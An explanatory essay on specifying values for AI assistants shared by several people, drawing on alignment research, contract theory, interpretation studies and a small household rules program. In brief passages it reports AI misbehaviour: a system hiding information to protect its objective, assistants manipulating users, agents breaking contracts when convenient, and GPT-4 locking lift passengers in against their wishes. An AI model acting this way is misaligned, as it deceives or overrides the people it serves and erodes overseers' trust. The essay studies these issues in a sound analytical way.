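# Specifying values for an AI assistant that serves several people with conflicting interests

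## Whom does a shared assistant serve, and what must be specified?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as to answer a question, book a table, or write and run code. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind report, defines an advanced assistant as an agent that plans and executes sequences of actions on behalf of a user, in line with that user's expectations. This definition refers to a single user, but a shared assistant acts for several people at once, such as a household, the staff of a clinic or a team of engineers. These people want different things, and what the assistant does for one of them often changes what the others get.

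Researchers call the task of making AI systems act on human wishes or values "value alignment". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides it into a technical question of how to encode values so that a system reliably does what it ought to, and a normative question of which values to encode and who has the right to decide. The normative question is hard even with one user, because what a person says, means, wants and would benefit from can all differ. With two users, the assistant may understand both perfectly and still be unable to satisfy them both.

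In September 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller complained that alignment researchers mostly seemed to picture either a single user, such as the lone passenger in a self-driving car, or the whole of humanity. His counterexample was a domestic robot in a family with a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot cannot please all five all the time, and Miller likened its position to that of a butler or a nanny who has to deal with other people's feuds and hidden agendas. Should it align with whoever bought it, whoever uses it most, or whoever its behaviour affects most? Those could easily be three different people. A parent presumably bought the robot, the teenager may use it most, and the grandparent, who is perhaps the most affected, may be unable to give it a coherent instruction.

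An assistant that serves parties with conflicting interests was close to a thought experiment in 2022, but by 2026 ordinary products fit that description. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, can now join channels in Slack, the workplace messaging service. Each channel has one Claude that interacts with everyone, so anyone can pick up a conversation where the last person left it. Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, describes a similar product from Slack itself, which puts coding agents from several companies into channels where a whole team can steer them. Personal agents have a single user, but a company runs them. On September 8, Meta released Muse, which browses, sends email and shops for its user. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than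 10 million people in the US and Canada set one up in about six weeks, that shopping is the most common use, and that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

### Stakeholders, principals and operators

The vocabulary for sorting these people comes mostly from economics, where a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager or citizens to a representative. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this model to AI. Human agents have desires of their own, whereas an AI system, on LaCroix's account, has only the objective that people programmed into it. Things can then go wrong because the objective is a poor stand-in for what people wanted, because people cannot see or check what the system is doing, or because the people themselves want incompatible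 things. The claim about programmed objectives is slightly too simple for models that pick up habits in training that nobody chose. But people would still disagree even if the system had no such habits, and LaCroix concludes that a system can be well aligned for one principal and badly aligned for another at the same time.

A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests the assistant's actions affect, whether or not that person is allowed to instruct it. A *principal* is a stakeholder on whose behalf the assistant acts and whose instructions count. An *operator* is the business that deploys the assistant in its product and gives it standing instructions before any user interacts with it. *Value specification* means stating, in rules, data or an objective, what the assistant should do and how much weight to give each stakeholder's interests.

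Writers define "principal" differently. LaCroix includes people whom a system merely affects. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly in its constitution for Claude, where the principals are Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its software and the end users. The Decoder, a news site, describes them as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. The narrow sense is more useful for a shared assistant because it distinguishes having a say over the assistant from being affected by it. LaCroix expects the most consequential failures where the people affected are not the ones who build, deploy or use the system.

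How a conflict can be resolved depends on who is on each side. When three friends share a flat and its assistant, all three are principals of equal standing. Unless they agree on a ranking, an instruction from one cannot settle a disagreement, because another can issue the opposite instruction. Workplaces usually already have a ranking by authority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test scenario in which a chief executive tells the assistant to halt development of a new model and draft a company-wide announcement, while an engineer tells it to carry on and post progress updates to a personal blog. A ranking by authority resolves this conflict.

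A user and an operator can also want different things, often because of money. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, prefers to buy flights directly from the airline, but Expedia, the travel agency, is a Muse partner and pays Meta. "The butler's loyalty can't be in two places," he writes, and he expects it to go to the paying partner. However, *Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch statement (2026), promises that each person stays in control of the agent and decides how much access it gets. *nanoMuse* (2026), a paper on an open-source agent whose developers read a copy of Muse's standing instructions, reports that those instructions have the agent work for one person, not for Meta or anyone else. That written commitment is about as clear as it could be, but it leaves earlier decisions open, such as which merchants Muse can deal with most easily. Osmonbekov points out that Meta gains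 influence over which sellers customers find in the first place. Azhar's argument rests on incentives, so showing that Muse actually favours paying merchants would require comparing what it buys with what its users would have wanted.

In the remaining case, a user's interests conflict with those of an affected outsider, who has given the assistant no instructions and may not know it exists. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta sees its smart glasses as a way to deliver an assistant that manages households, and that the service could reportedly gather "continuous audio" and take photos every few seconds. The wearer is a principal, but a friend across the table is only a stakeholder, even though the glasses record the friend's conversation. Miller's example is an advice system for a US platoon, where the outsiders include a few thousand civilians on the battlefield.

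### The four-party account

Gabriel and colleagues combine most of these relations in one scheme. They argue that alignment is "tetradic", meaning that it involves the assistant, the user, the developer and society, and that a good assistant gives due weight to the pressure from each. The assistant pursues whatever goals its design has given it. Users have preferences, interests and values, and sometimes plan to use the assistant in ways its designers never intended. Developers generally want satisfied users, but companies also want revenue, and states have national goals. Society includes both users and non-users, and an assistant should at least avoid imposing certain harms on it.

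On this account, an assistant is misaligned when it *disproportionately* favours one party at another's expense. Gabriel and colleagues list six ways this can happen.

| Party favoured | Party who loses | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | The assistant manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| Assistant | Society | The same manipulation has a social cost, such as misinformation |
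| User | Society | The user dominates other people or shifts costs onto them |
| Developer | User | The product manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | The developer profits while creating undue risk or weakening institutions |
| Society | User | Limits on the user go too far in the name of, say, national security |

Gabriel and colleagues add two failures that help nobody. A product can break and harm its user, or it can treat people unfairly. They deliberately leave two pairings off the list, both of which favour the user. The first favours the user over the developer, as when strong privacy protection deprives the developer of valuable data. This may make the business fail, but it is not an ethical fault. The second favours the user over the assistant, as when the user redirects it to a goal other than the one it is pursuing. Gabriel and colleagues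 see no moral problem with this, provided that the assistant has no moral standing and the use does not harm society.

They want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users because of the case in the third row. An assistant that did everything its user asked would help that user get ahead of people who have no assistant, at work or in the queue for public services. The last row is included because limiting an assistant's loyalty to its user can also go too far.

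Gabriel and colleagues ask how much favour is disproportionate, and answer that the principles should come out of a fair process of social deliberation and have people's active endorsement. That may be right for a product with millions of users, but it is not much help to a family with a disagreement to settle on a Saturday morning. The scheme also treats "the user" as one position. If Miller's robot sides with the teenager against the grandparent, it favours one user over another, and the table has no separate row for that. The case can be fitted under the third row, because Gabriel and colleagues note that a single user may harm other users, and their "society" includes users. But it is odd to class a grandparent who shares the assistant as "society", and conflict between users is an everyday problem for a shared assistant.

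### How one person's interests affect another's

People's interests interact when one person's outcome depends on more than what the assistant does for that person. Without such interaction, a shared assistant would amount to several private assistants, and nobody would have to weigh one person's interests against another's. Interests can interact in more than one way.

People who share an assistant may draw on the same limited resource. Anthropic lets administrators cap what each Slack channel spends on Claude, so an engineer who starts a long job in the morning can leave colleagues with little to spend later, even though each request was reasonable on its own.

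One person's outcome may depend on what another gets. Suppose two colleagues ask the same assistant for help with their applications for the same promotion. Each improvement to one application lowers the other applicant's chances, so the assistant cannot help both as much as possible. The dependence can also be positive. In Yang and colleagues' scheduling task, a meeting slot is good for one attendee only if the other required attendees can make it.

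A shared assistant may know something on behalf of one person that another may not see. Yang and colleagues describe an assistant in charge of a salary database. The director of human resources is entitled to know total salary expenditure, but an engineer who asks whether pay cuts are coming is not entitled to an answer. In Claude Tag, administrators decide what each channel's Claude can reach, and a Claude set up for sales passes neither its memories nor its data to engineering. This works as long as everyone in a channel is allowed to see the same information. Privacy is harder to protect when the private information affects a joint decision. For example, an assistant that moves a meeting because one attendee has a hospital appointment must justify the new time to everyone else without giving the reason.

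### Three people and a day out

Ana, Ben and Cleo share an assistant and ask it to choose one day out for all three. They could go to a lake, a beach or a museum.

| Outing | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Beach | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Museum | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The figures are *utilities*, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for one person. They show how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order of preference. Ana likes the lake only slightly more than the beach, but twice as much as the museum. Comparing Ana's 10 with Cleo's 1 also requires assuming that a point means the same thing for both of them, which nobody can establish just by watching what each of them chooses. This example assumes that it does, and that all three people have told the truth.

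A *weight* is the number that multiplies one person's utility before it is added to the others'. If Cleo has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, her 5 for the museum counts as 10. Even giving everyone a weight of 1 is a position that somebody has to defend.

A choice is *Pareto-optimal* when no alternative would make one person better off without making another worse off. A fourth outing with utilities of 9, 7 and 2 would not be Pareto-optimal, because the beach gives Cleo one more point and leaves nobody worse off. The assistant could therefore drop the fourth outing without anyone objecting. All three outings in the table are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another makes somebody worse off.

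Even in a case this small, whoever sets up the assistant has a good deal to specify. They must decide whether only these three people count or also the friend who would join them at the lake, how much weight each person gets, whether anyone may overrule the rest, and whether the assistant may tell Ana how little Cleo likes the lake. In their formal model, Yang and colleagues take the corresponding items as given, namely the weights, the precedence among users and the access rules. Cleo's 1 might reflect a considered judgement or a bad mood, so whoever sets up the assistant must also decide whether it should go by each person's instructions, intentions, preferences as revealed by behaviour, preferences on reflection, interests or values. Gabriel's 2020 paper sets out these options at length.

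A developer can put the answers into rules, an objective for the assistant to maximise, or examples. The usual way to use examples is *supervised learning*, which means training a model to reproduce the correct answers, or labels, attached to example cases. Here each case would be a household with its preferences, and the label would be the outing that somebody judged to be right. The developer hopes that the trained model will also choose well for households that were not among the examples. Gabriel objects to all such indirect methods because someone must still decide whose examples to learn from. A person who labels the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo "lake" has taken a view on how much Cleo's 1 should count, even if they never thought of it as a number.

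## Why can its rules not be written out in full?

Writing rules is the most direct way to specify an assistant's conduct, because anyone can read them and check whether the assistant followed them. The obvious worry is that there are too many cases to cover. If n people each rank m options from best to worst without ties, each person has m! possible rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), and the group has (m!)ⁿ combinations. Ana, Ben and Cleo, with their three outings, have 6³ = 216 combinations. Five people with four outings have 24⁵, or 7,962,624. Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. If each of the nine figures in the household's table could be any whole number from 1 to 10, there would be a billion possible tables.

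One line can cover any number of cases, so nobody needs to write a billion rules. "Follow the majority", meaning "go to the place that most people put first", settles 168 of the 216 combinations. In the other 48, all three people have different first choices, and a second line such as "if there is no majority, Ana decides" settles those. Similarly, schoolchildren learn to multiply any two numbers without memorising infinitely many products. So the number of cases alone does not make the rules hard to write.

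LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, give a subtler version of the counting argument. They suggest that the number of explicit rules needed to approximate a principle like "do no harm" grows, possibly exponentially, as the range of possible actions widens. They draw this from neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. Many such networks are mathematically equivalent to a set of simple linear rules, and that set grows exponentially as the network gains layers. But the same reply applies, because the network is itself a compact description of all those rules. The remaining claim is that whatever people use to judge harm may not fit into a list short enough to write down. In support, LaCroix and Bengio can point to the large improvement when AI researchers moved from hand-written rules to networks that learn from examples.

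The two lines about the day out are short and complete, and they send everyone to the lake, where Cleo's utility is 1. Rules that cover every case are easy to write, but it is much harder to write rules whose results people will still accept in cases the author didn't foresee.

### Unforeseen situations

A rule's author must decide in advance which facts it depends on. The majority rule depends only on first choices, so it still selects the lake if Ben sprains his ankle the night before or toxic algae close the lake. Its author can add exceptions for injuries and closures, but not for problems they don't think of. With several people, more facts become relevant because something that happens to one person can affect another. For example, if Ben is the only one who drives, his sprained ankle also affects Ana.

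In 2020 Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that she often got stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stalled in the street. Programmers had told the cars to avoid contact with moving objects, so they stopped for things like plastic bags blowing in the wind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell concludes more generally that no designer can list and correctly weight all the goals, exceptions and caveats, or even know what the right ones are.

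A gap in the rules does more damage when the system pursues an objective as hard as it can. LaCroix and Bengio consider a company that already makes as much profit as the law allows. If removing a law would let it make more, its best plan was already at the limit of that law. In many optimisation problems (though not all, as they concede), the best solution lies on the boundary of what the constraints permit, where a small mistake in the wording matters most. An assistant that must get a team to a conference as conveniently as possible for under $500 a person will tend to spend $499 a person, and if the rule omits baggage fees, the team will probably go over budget.

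### Words that need judgement

Suppose a clinic tells its assistant to deal with urgent requests first. A receptionist needs a staff rota by noon, and a doctor wants to warn a patient about a dangerous drug combination before the next dose at three. The rota comes first if "urgent" means having the nearest deadline, but the warning comes first if it means having the most serious consequences. The clinic can define the word as "due within two hours", but that puts the rota first, which is probably not what anyone wanted.

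*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much room for interpretation such terms leave. The researchers reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as rules, then asked five open-weight language models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, this happened on more than 85%.

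Unanimity among five models is a demanding standard. If each model independently departed from the usual reading one time in ten, at least one would do so in about 41% of conversations. But for that figure to reach 85%, each model would have to depart from the usual reading about a third of the time, which is a lot for a rule that is supposed to guide behaviour.

Some of this disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies. Readers could differ, for example, on whether a pancake recipe can "recognize a right to universal equality". He and colleagues point out that current methods of training on written principles do not check for this. Their attempt to repair the rules suggests the same explanation. They had a model redraft five contested rules until simulated readers with different approaches to interpretation agreed more often. A duty to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and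 cruelty became a duty not to "promote or condone" them. The average entropy of the verdicts, which is zero when all readers agree and rises as they disagree more, fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

The new version is easier to apply, since a pancake recipe plainly does not promote torture, but it is also a different rule. An assistant that changes the subject when a user praises torture breaks the old rule but obeys the new one. Most of the seven people He and colleagues asked saw no substantial shift in meaning, but in cases like this the shift determines whether the assistant has broken the rule. He and colleagues also warn that more consistent verdicts may not match what a rule's author intended.

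Another remedy is to specify how the rules should be interpreted. When He and colleagues instructed the models to interpret rules narrowly, or broadly, or by one of ten other principles that lawyers use, the models usually disagreed less, though how much less depended on the rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites an old objection from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that principles of interpretation are themselves general rules in general terms, so they need interpreting too. They can reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, which is consistent with the experiment's results.

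Definitions can improve with use. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which models from different companies classify the same conversation according to a written definition. Where they disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a particular passage and drafts a correction, which a person accepts or rejects. Each round puts into writing a ruling that somebody had made implicitly. This seems a sensible way to maintain a rulebook, but it finds a gap only after some conversation has exposed it. People who share an assistant may also disagree about how to close the gap.

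### Rules that clash

Rules that are each reasonable can be impossible to follow together. Suppose the household has adopted "follow the majority" and "never choose an outing that anyone rates below 3". The majority wants the lake, but Cleo rates it 1. The household can fix this by giving the second rule priority. That rules out the lake, and Ana and Ben then outvote Cleo in favour of the beach.

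Giving one rule priority over another also has a drawback, because the higher rule wins however little is at stake. If Cleo's rating of the beach fell from 3 to 2, the beach would be ruled out as well and everyone would go to the museum. Ana would lose four points and Ben two because of a one-point change in Cleo's rating.

Developers' own rulebooks contain clashes of this kind. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use. They had AI models write more than 300,000 requests, each with two of those values in conflict, and collected answers from twelve leading models. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

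Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Three AI judges voted on each response. All five models violated the spec on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of a sample where their responses had disagreed sharply. If five different responses all break the rules, there may be no response that follows them. For example, an instruction to assume that users have good intentions repeatedly conflicted with the restrictions on dangerous information. When a question could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm, a model can't refuse without breaking the instruction or answer without breaking the restrictions.

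These percentages do not measure how often clashes arise in everyday use, since Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke them. The judges were also an imperfect measure, since any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses, mostly because they read the document differently. One judge accepted a homeschooling plan that omitted evolution, on the grounds that everything in the plan was true, while another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out an established theory.

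Even ranked rules can fail when their wording is open to interpretation. In one experiment, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which put preventing harm to humans above obeying them. After earlier passengers had mentioned a virus and a lockdown, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety, then later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good. The order of the laws was clear throughout, but GPT-4 had to interpret "harm", and its interpretation changed.

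### Disagreement over which rule to adopt

Someone still has to choose which rule to adopt, even if every rule is clear. Ana might propose following the majority, which leads to the lake. Cleo might propose choosing whatever is best for the person who comes off worst, which leads to the museum, since nobody there gets less than 5. Both rules are short and have respectable defenders. But each leads to its proposer's favourite outing, so the argument about where to go becomes an argument about which rule to use. Theorems about voting show that no way of combining rankings has every property people want from it, so a cleverer rule is unlikely to satisfy everyone.

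Larger groups have the same difficulty. He and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for an AI model. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. One statement was that AI "should be accepting of all races, ages, religions, sexual orientations", and another that it "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The organisers kept statements that won enough support across groups of like-minded voters and filtered out many conflicts, but He and colleagues still found clashes in the final list.

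Vague terms often enter a rulebook because of this sort of disagreement. As He and colleagues observe, drafters of legislation find it easier to support a text with several possible meanings, since each drafter can have a preferred one in mind. Ana, Ben and Cleo could all sign a rule that the assistant must "be fair", then find out on Saturday morning that Ana meant majority voting and Cleo meant taking turns. Asking them to define the word beforehand would only make them have the same disagreement earlier.

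### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied how people try to settle in advance what someone else should do, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every possible action in every possible state of the world. Under such a contract, the agent would always do best by doing what the principal wants. Real contracts hardly ever come close. For example, two parties who agree on the delivery of 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 don't mean to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but their agreement leaves these exceptions out.

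Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair the reasons contracts have gaps with the reasons designers misstate an AI system's objective. The last column shows how these reasons apply to a shared assistant.

| Why a contract has a gap | Counterpart in an AI system | Example in a shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The parties did not think of a case | The designer overlooks a side effect | Nobody mentioned injuries |
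| Thinking and drafting cost too much | Engineering costs too much | A family will not spend an evening on rules for one outing |
| No court could verify the condition | No known method can train the system on it | Nobody can check whether Cleo's 1 is really a 3 |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the objective | The household expects to change its rules |
| The parties expect a third party to fill the gap | The same | A manager will settle disputes as they arise |
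| One party gains by keeping quiet | The system may hide information to protect its current objective | A colleague conceals that her deadline has moved |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. People who expect to know more next month have good reason not to commit today. Adding terms can even make a contract worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a classic result about agents with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, if a company rewards its AI assistant for the number of meetings it schedules, the assistant may schedule so many that it irritates the staff.

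Since gaps in contracts are unavoidable, economists ask who should make the decisions a contract leaves open. One standard answer is to give control to the party whose decisions in those gaps matter most to the joint result. In a household, the driver might therefore decide anything to do with the road. But this approach assumes that the parties want the largest joint result, and it does not specify how they should share it.

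### What courts and norms supply

People manage well with incomplete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward does not depend on vases. A worker whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase. Her contract does not mention vases either, but a court might make her pay for the damage, her employer might fire her, and she would probably feel ashamed. Law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, and she and her employer know this when they sign.

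Programming a box-carrying robot with the rule "never break a vase" would not work. If the boxes contained equipment for trauma patients, nobody would care about the vase. But the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that a community's norms, like a complete contract, are impossible to write out in full. They want AI systems to predict, as a human worker can, what the people around them would condemn, and to count that condemnation against an action.

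Today's assistants have part of this ability. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the contract comparison to language models and accept that models absorb many signals about norms from their training text. A current model hardly needs to be told about vases. Local custom is harder, and they give the example of a model that recommends a bar for the evening in a region where alcohol is forbidden. A household's customs are more local still, and a model can't learn from its training text that, in a particular home, whoever cooked on Friday gets to choose on Saturday.

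Stańczak and colleagues define the contract as a pair consisting of what the model does with a prompt and the reward it receives for the resulting text. The reward usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. Those people see only a limited number of prompts, and on other prompts the reward model may reward the wrong thing. A model trained to be helpful may learn to write long answers because they score well. A term such as "no harmful bias" also has no fixed meaning, because what counts as "harmful" and as "bias" depends on the context.

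Stańczak and colleagues describe a model as accepting or rejecting the contract, where rejection means that the model never settles into the desired behaviour. The comparison to bargaining is loose, because a model in training has no real opportunity to turn down the terms, but the point about gaps does not depend on it.

Assistants also lack the institutions that support human agreements. He and colleagues list how American law deals with unclear wording: courts follow earlier rulings, higher courts review lower ones, legislatures leave records of what they meant, and judges can strike down a law that is too vague. They find nothing comparable in the usual way of training models on written principles. An assistant also doesn't face damages or a bad reputation, so its developers have to build any such penalty into its training.

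Having assistants negotiate the missing terms, one on behalf of each person, may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents drew up contracts in ordinary language. Although this makes it easy to write a condition such as "unless it rains", the agents failed to include such contingencies, and their contracts were worth less than those of a simple hand-written strategy of making concessions. The agents also broke contracts when it suited them. The paper concludes that reliable compliance will need real institutional incentives, much as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would expect.

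### How much talking would agreement take?

Even with better wording and better institutions, finding out what everyone thinks would still take communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, works out a minimum for how much. The model has N agents, some people and some AI systems, and M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. One objective might be how much Cleo would enjoy the lake, which depends on the weather, the crowds and her mood. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the actual one, send each other messages and revise their estimates.

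They have reached agreement when, for every objective f and every pair of agents i and k,

Pr( |Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

Here Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects. Two estimates agree if they differ by at most ε (epsilon), and δ (delta) is the maximum allowed probability that a pair of estimates ends up further apart than that.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, where M is the number of objectives and N is the number of agents. Doubling the objectives therefore doubles the minimum, and doubling the agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should settle on a short list of values.

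The minimum is tiny for a small household. Ana, Ben, Cleo and the assistant make four agents, and the nine figures in their table make nine objectives. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 480 bits, or sixty characters of plain text, ignoring a constant factor that the proof leaves unspecified. Nayebi also gives a procedure that is certain to reach agreement, but for the same household, with δ also at 0.1, it is only guaranteed to do so within roughly 120 billion messages. The worst case for a group of this size could lie anywhere between these two figures, so a family can learn little from the theorem about its own case.

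The work required becomes alarmingly large because of D, the number of states that an objective distinguishes. Thirty yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion states. For one broad class of methods, in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually, the minimum amount of communication grows in proportion to D when starting beliefs differ by a given amount. For agents with limited computing power, who learn about one another's beliefs by drawing samples, Nayebi constructs cases in which the work grows exponentially with D. In those cases, the agents disagree about something so rare that they must draw an enormous number of samples to find it. Anything that rare barely affects an average, so it matters mainly when it would be a disaster. Nayebi therefore advises developers to focus on situations where safety is at stake.

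One of Nayebi's examples has just two limited agents, one objective and tolerances of one half. The upper limit on the number of computing steps is a number with about 19 trillion digits, so this guarantee is useless in practice. But the limit applies to one particular procedure, which also has to make the agents' exchanges loosely resemble those of perfect reasoners, and a simpler procedure might be enough.

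The basic minimum assumes agents who reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, report honestly and lose no messages. Nayebi argues that if even these agents can need many messages to agree, real people and real assistants will find agreement harder. This is right about the worst case, but ordinary groups may be far from it, since people who live or work together usually share many beliefs. Once the agents share a common starting point, D no longer appears in Nayebi's limit on the number of messages that ideal agents still need. The result does not rule out rough agreement on a few values, and Nayebi calls alignment "tractable in principle" when the objectives are few and well chosen.

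The agents in this model all estimate the same scores and differ only in what they believe about the world, so any agreement they reach is about facts. Ana, Ben, Cleo and the assistant could all agree that the lake is worth 10 to Ana and 1 to Cleo and still have to decide where to go.

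## Which conflicts between people can a fixed program settle?

A household that turns its rules into a program at least knows that the program will be *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. If Ana, Ben and Cleo enter the same ratings two weeks running, they get the same outing twice. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so they may answer the same request differently the second time. Developers can turn the randomness off, but nobody can predict a model's answers by reading its billions of numbers, whereas Cleo can read a ten-line program and work out how its rules will affect her.

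A deterministic program can still decide badly or stop without deciding. Which conflicts it can settle depends on what it looks up or calculates.

### Ranks, permissions and sums

An *authority order* is a fixed ranking of people. When their instructions conflict, the program follows the one from the highest-ranked sender, without needing to know how much anyone cares. The ranking can differ by subject, so that Ben, who drives, comes first on anything to do with the car, and Cleo on her own room. If the top two people have equal rank, the order can't settle their conflict. A programmer could add the tie-break "the latest instruction wins", but then Ana and Cleo would keep resending theirs until it was time to leave.

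An *access list* records who may learn each piece of information, and the program checks the list whenever someone asks. This controls what the assistant discloses, but not what people can work out from its decisions. Suppose that only Cleo may see her ratings, and that the household has told the assistant to choose the outing whose lowest rating is highest. The assistant picks the museum. Ana knows that she and Ben both rated the lake at 9 or more and the museum at 5, so she can infer that Cleo rated the lake at 5 or less.

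A *welfare formula* adds up everyone's utilities, using fixed weights, and picks the outing with the highest total. With every weight at 1, the lake gets 20, the beach 19 and the museum 15. If Cleo's weight is w and the others keep a weight of 1, the totals are:

- Lake: 19 + w
- Beach: 16 + 3w
- Museum: 10 + 5w

The lake wins if w is below 1.5, the beach if w is between 1.5 and 3, and the museum if w is above 3. So the formula can settle disagreements between equals, except for the occasional tie. But anyone who sets Cleo's weight after seeing the ratings is effectively choosing the outing. Setting the weight before anyone knows the options is fairer, although Cleo may still object to it.

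### A household assistant in a few lines

This program combines an authority order that varies by topic with an access list:

```
in_charge = { car: [Ben], cleos_room: [Cleo], outing: [Ana, Ben, Cleo] }
may_see   = { calendar: [Ana, Ben, Cleo], cleos_ratings: [Cleo] }

when people send instructions about a topic:
    if topic is not in in_charge:     stop, "no rule"
    orders = instructions from people in in_charge[topic]
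    if orders is empty:               do nothing
    if all orders are the same:       carry them out
    otherwise:                        stop, "equals disagree"

when a person asks for an item:
    if item is not in may_see:        stop, "no rule"
    if person is in may_see[item]:    show it
    otherwise:                        refuse
```

Suppose Ana tells the assistant to schedule the car for nine and Ben tells it eight. Only Ben is in charge of the car, so the program discards Ana's instruction and schedules the car for eight. If Ana then asks to see Cleo's ratings, the program refuses because her name is not next to that item on the access list. The program would settle both conflicts the same way every time.

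Now Ana tells the assistant to book the lake and Cleo tells it to book the museum. Both are in charge of outings, so the program keeps both instructions, finds that they differ and stops. During the trip, Cleo has an allergic reaction and Ana asks for Cleo's medical notes. Nobody put medical notes on the access list, so the program stops again.

A programmer could easily replace both stops with a decision. Using the welfare formula with equal weights whenever equals disagree would send everyone to the lake. Refusing every request for an unlisted item would give Ana a definite but dangerous answer about the medical notes. A rota would be a better addition for outings, provided all three agree to it. If Ana chooses this week, Ben next week and Cleo the week after, the program only has to check the date, and nobody has to compare Ana's 10 with Cleo's 1.

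### What happened in real homes

People who share a smart home already disagree over its thermostats, lights, locks and speakers. *KRATOS* (2019), a proposal for managing access in shared homes, describes most existing platforms as giving each user either full control or none. People want finer distinctions than that. In a survey reported in Technology Networks' *The House Rules for a Smart Home*, respondents wanted to give a spouse almost all rights, a neighbour almost none, and teenagers, children, visiting relatives and babysitters each a different set. A programmer could quickly turn those answers into access lists.

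In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) tested whether people would use such lists. Nineteen participants in seven Seattle-area households tried an app for about a month. The app had separate roles for administrators, children and guests, and could stop people from operating a device when they were not near it. Someone without permission could still use a device if an authorised person was nearby or approved their request.

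The participants thought of many uses for restrictions. One mother wanted her nanny to control the lights only while she was in the house. Another did not want her children to change the automatic porch light. In one couple, a partner had accidentally changed the music from outside the room. Yet most households experimented for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive settings. The only household that kept restrictions on its devices was a flat of three roommates, who each controlled the lights in their own bedroom. They liked the rule, but none of them ever tried to switch another's lights.

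The most common explanation was trust. Participants also found the restrictions inconvenient, because they needed to turn off forgotten lights remotely more often than they needed to stop each other from doing so. More precise rules also meant more settings. The app originally had three location options per device, but participants wanted to set them separately for each person, which would raise the number of options from 42 to 126 in a home with 14 devices and three users. The mother never added the nanny to the app because it was too much effort. In another home, a mother-in-law controlled devices by talking to an Amazon Echo speaker, which bypassed the app's restrictions.

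Zeng and Roesner's study is weak evidence that families rarely fight over devices. They deliberately studied cooperative households and interviewed their members together, when people may not have wanted to mention quarrels. The participants also chose their own devices, mostly ones that weren't very intrusive, such as lights and sensors. The study is better evidence that access rules take effort to set up and maintain, and that people who trust each other often won't bother with them.

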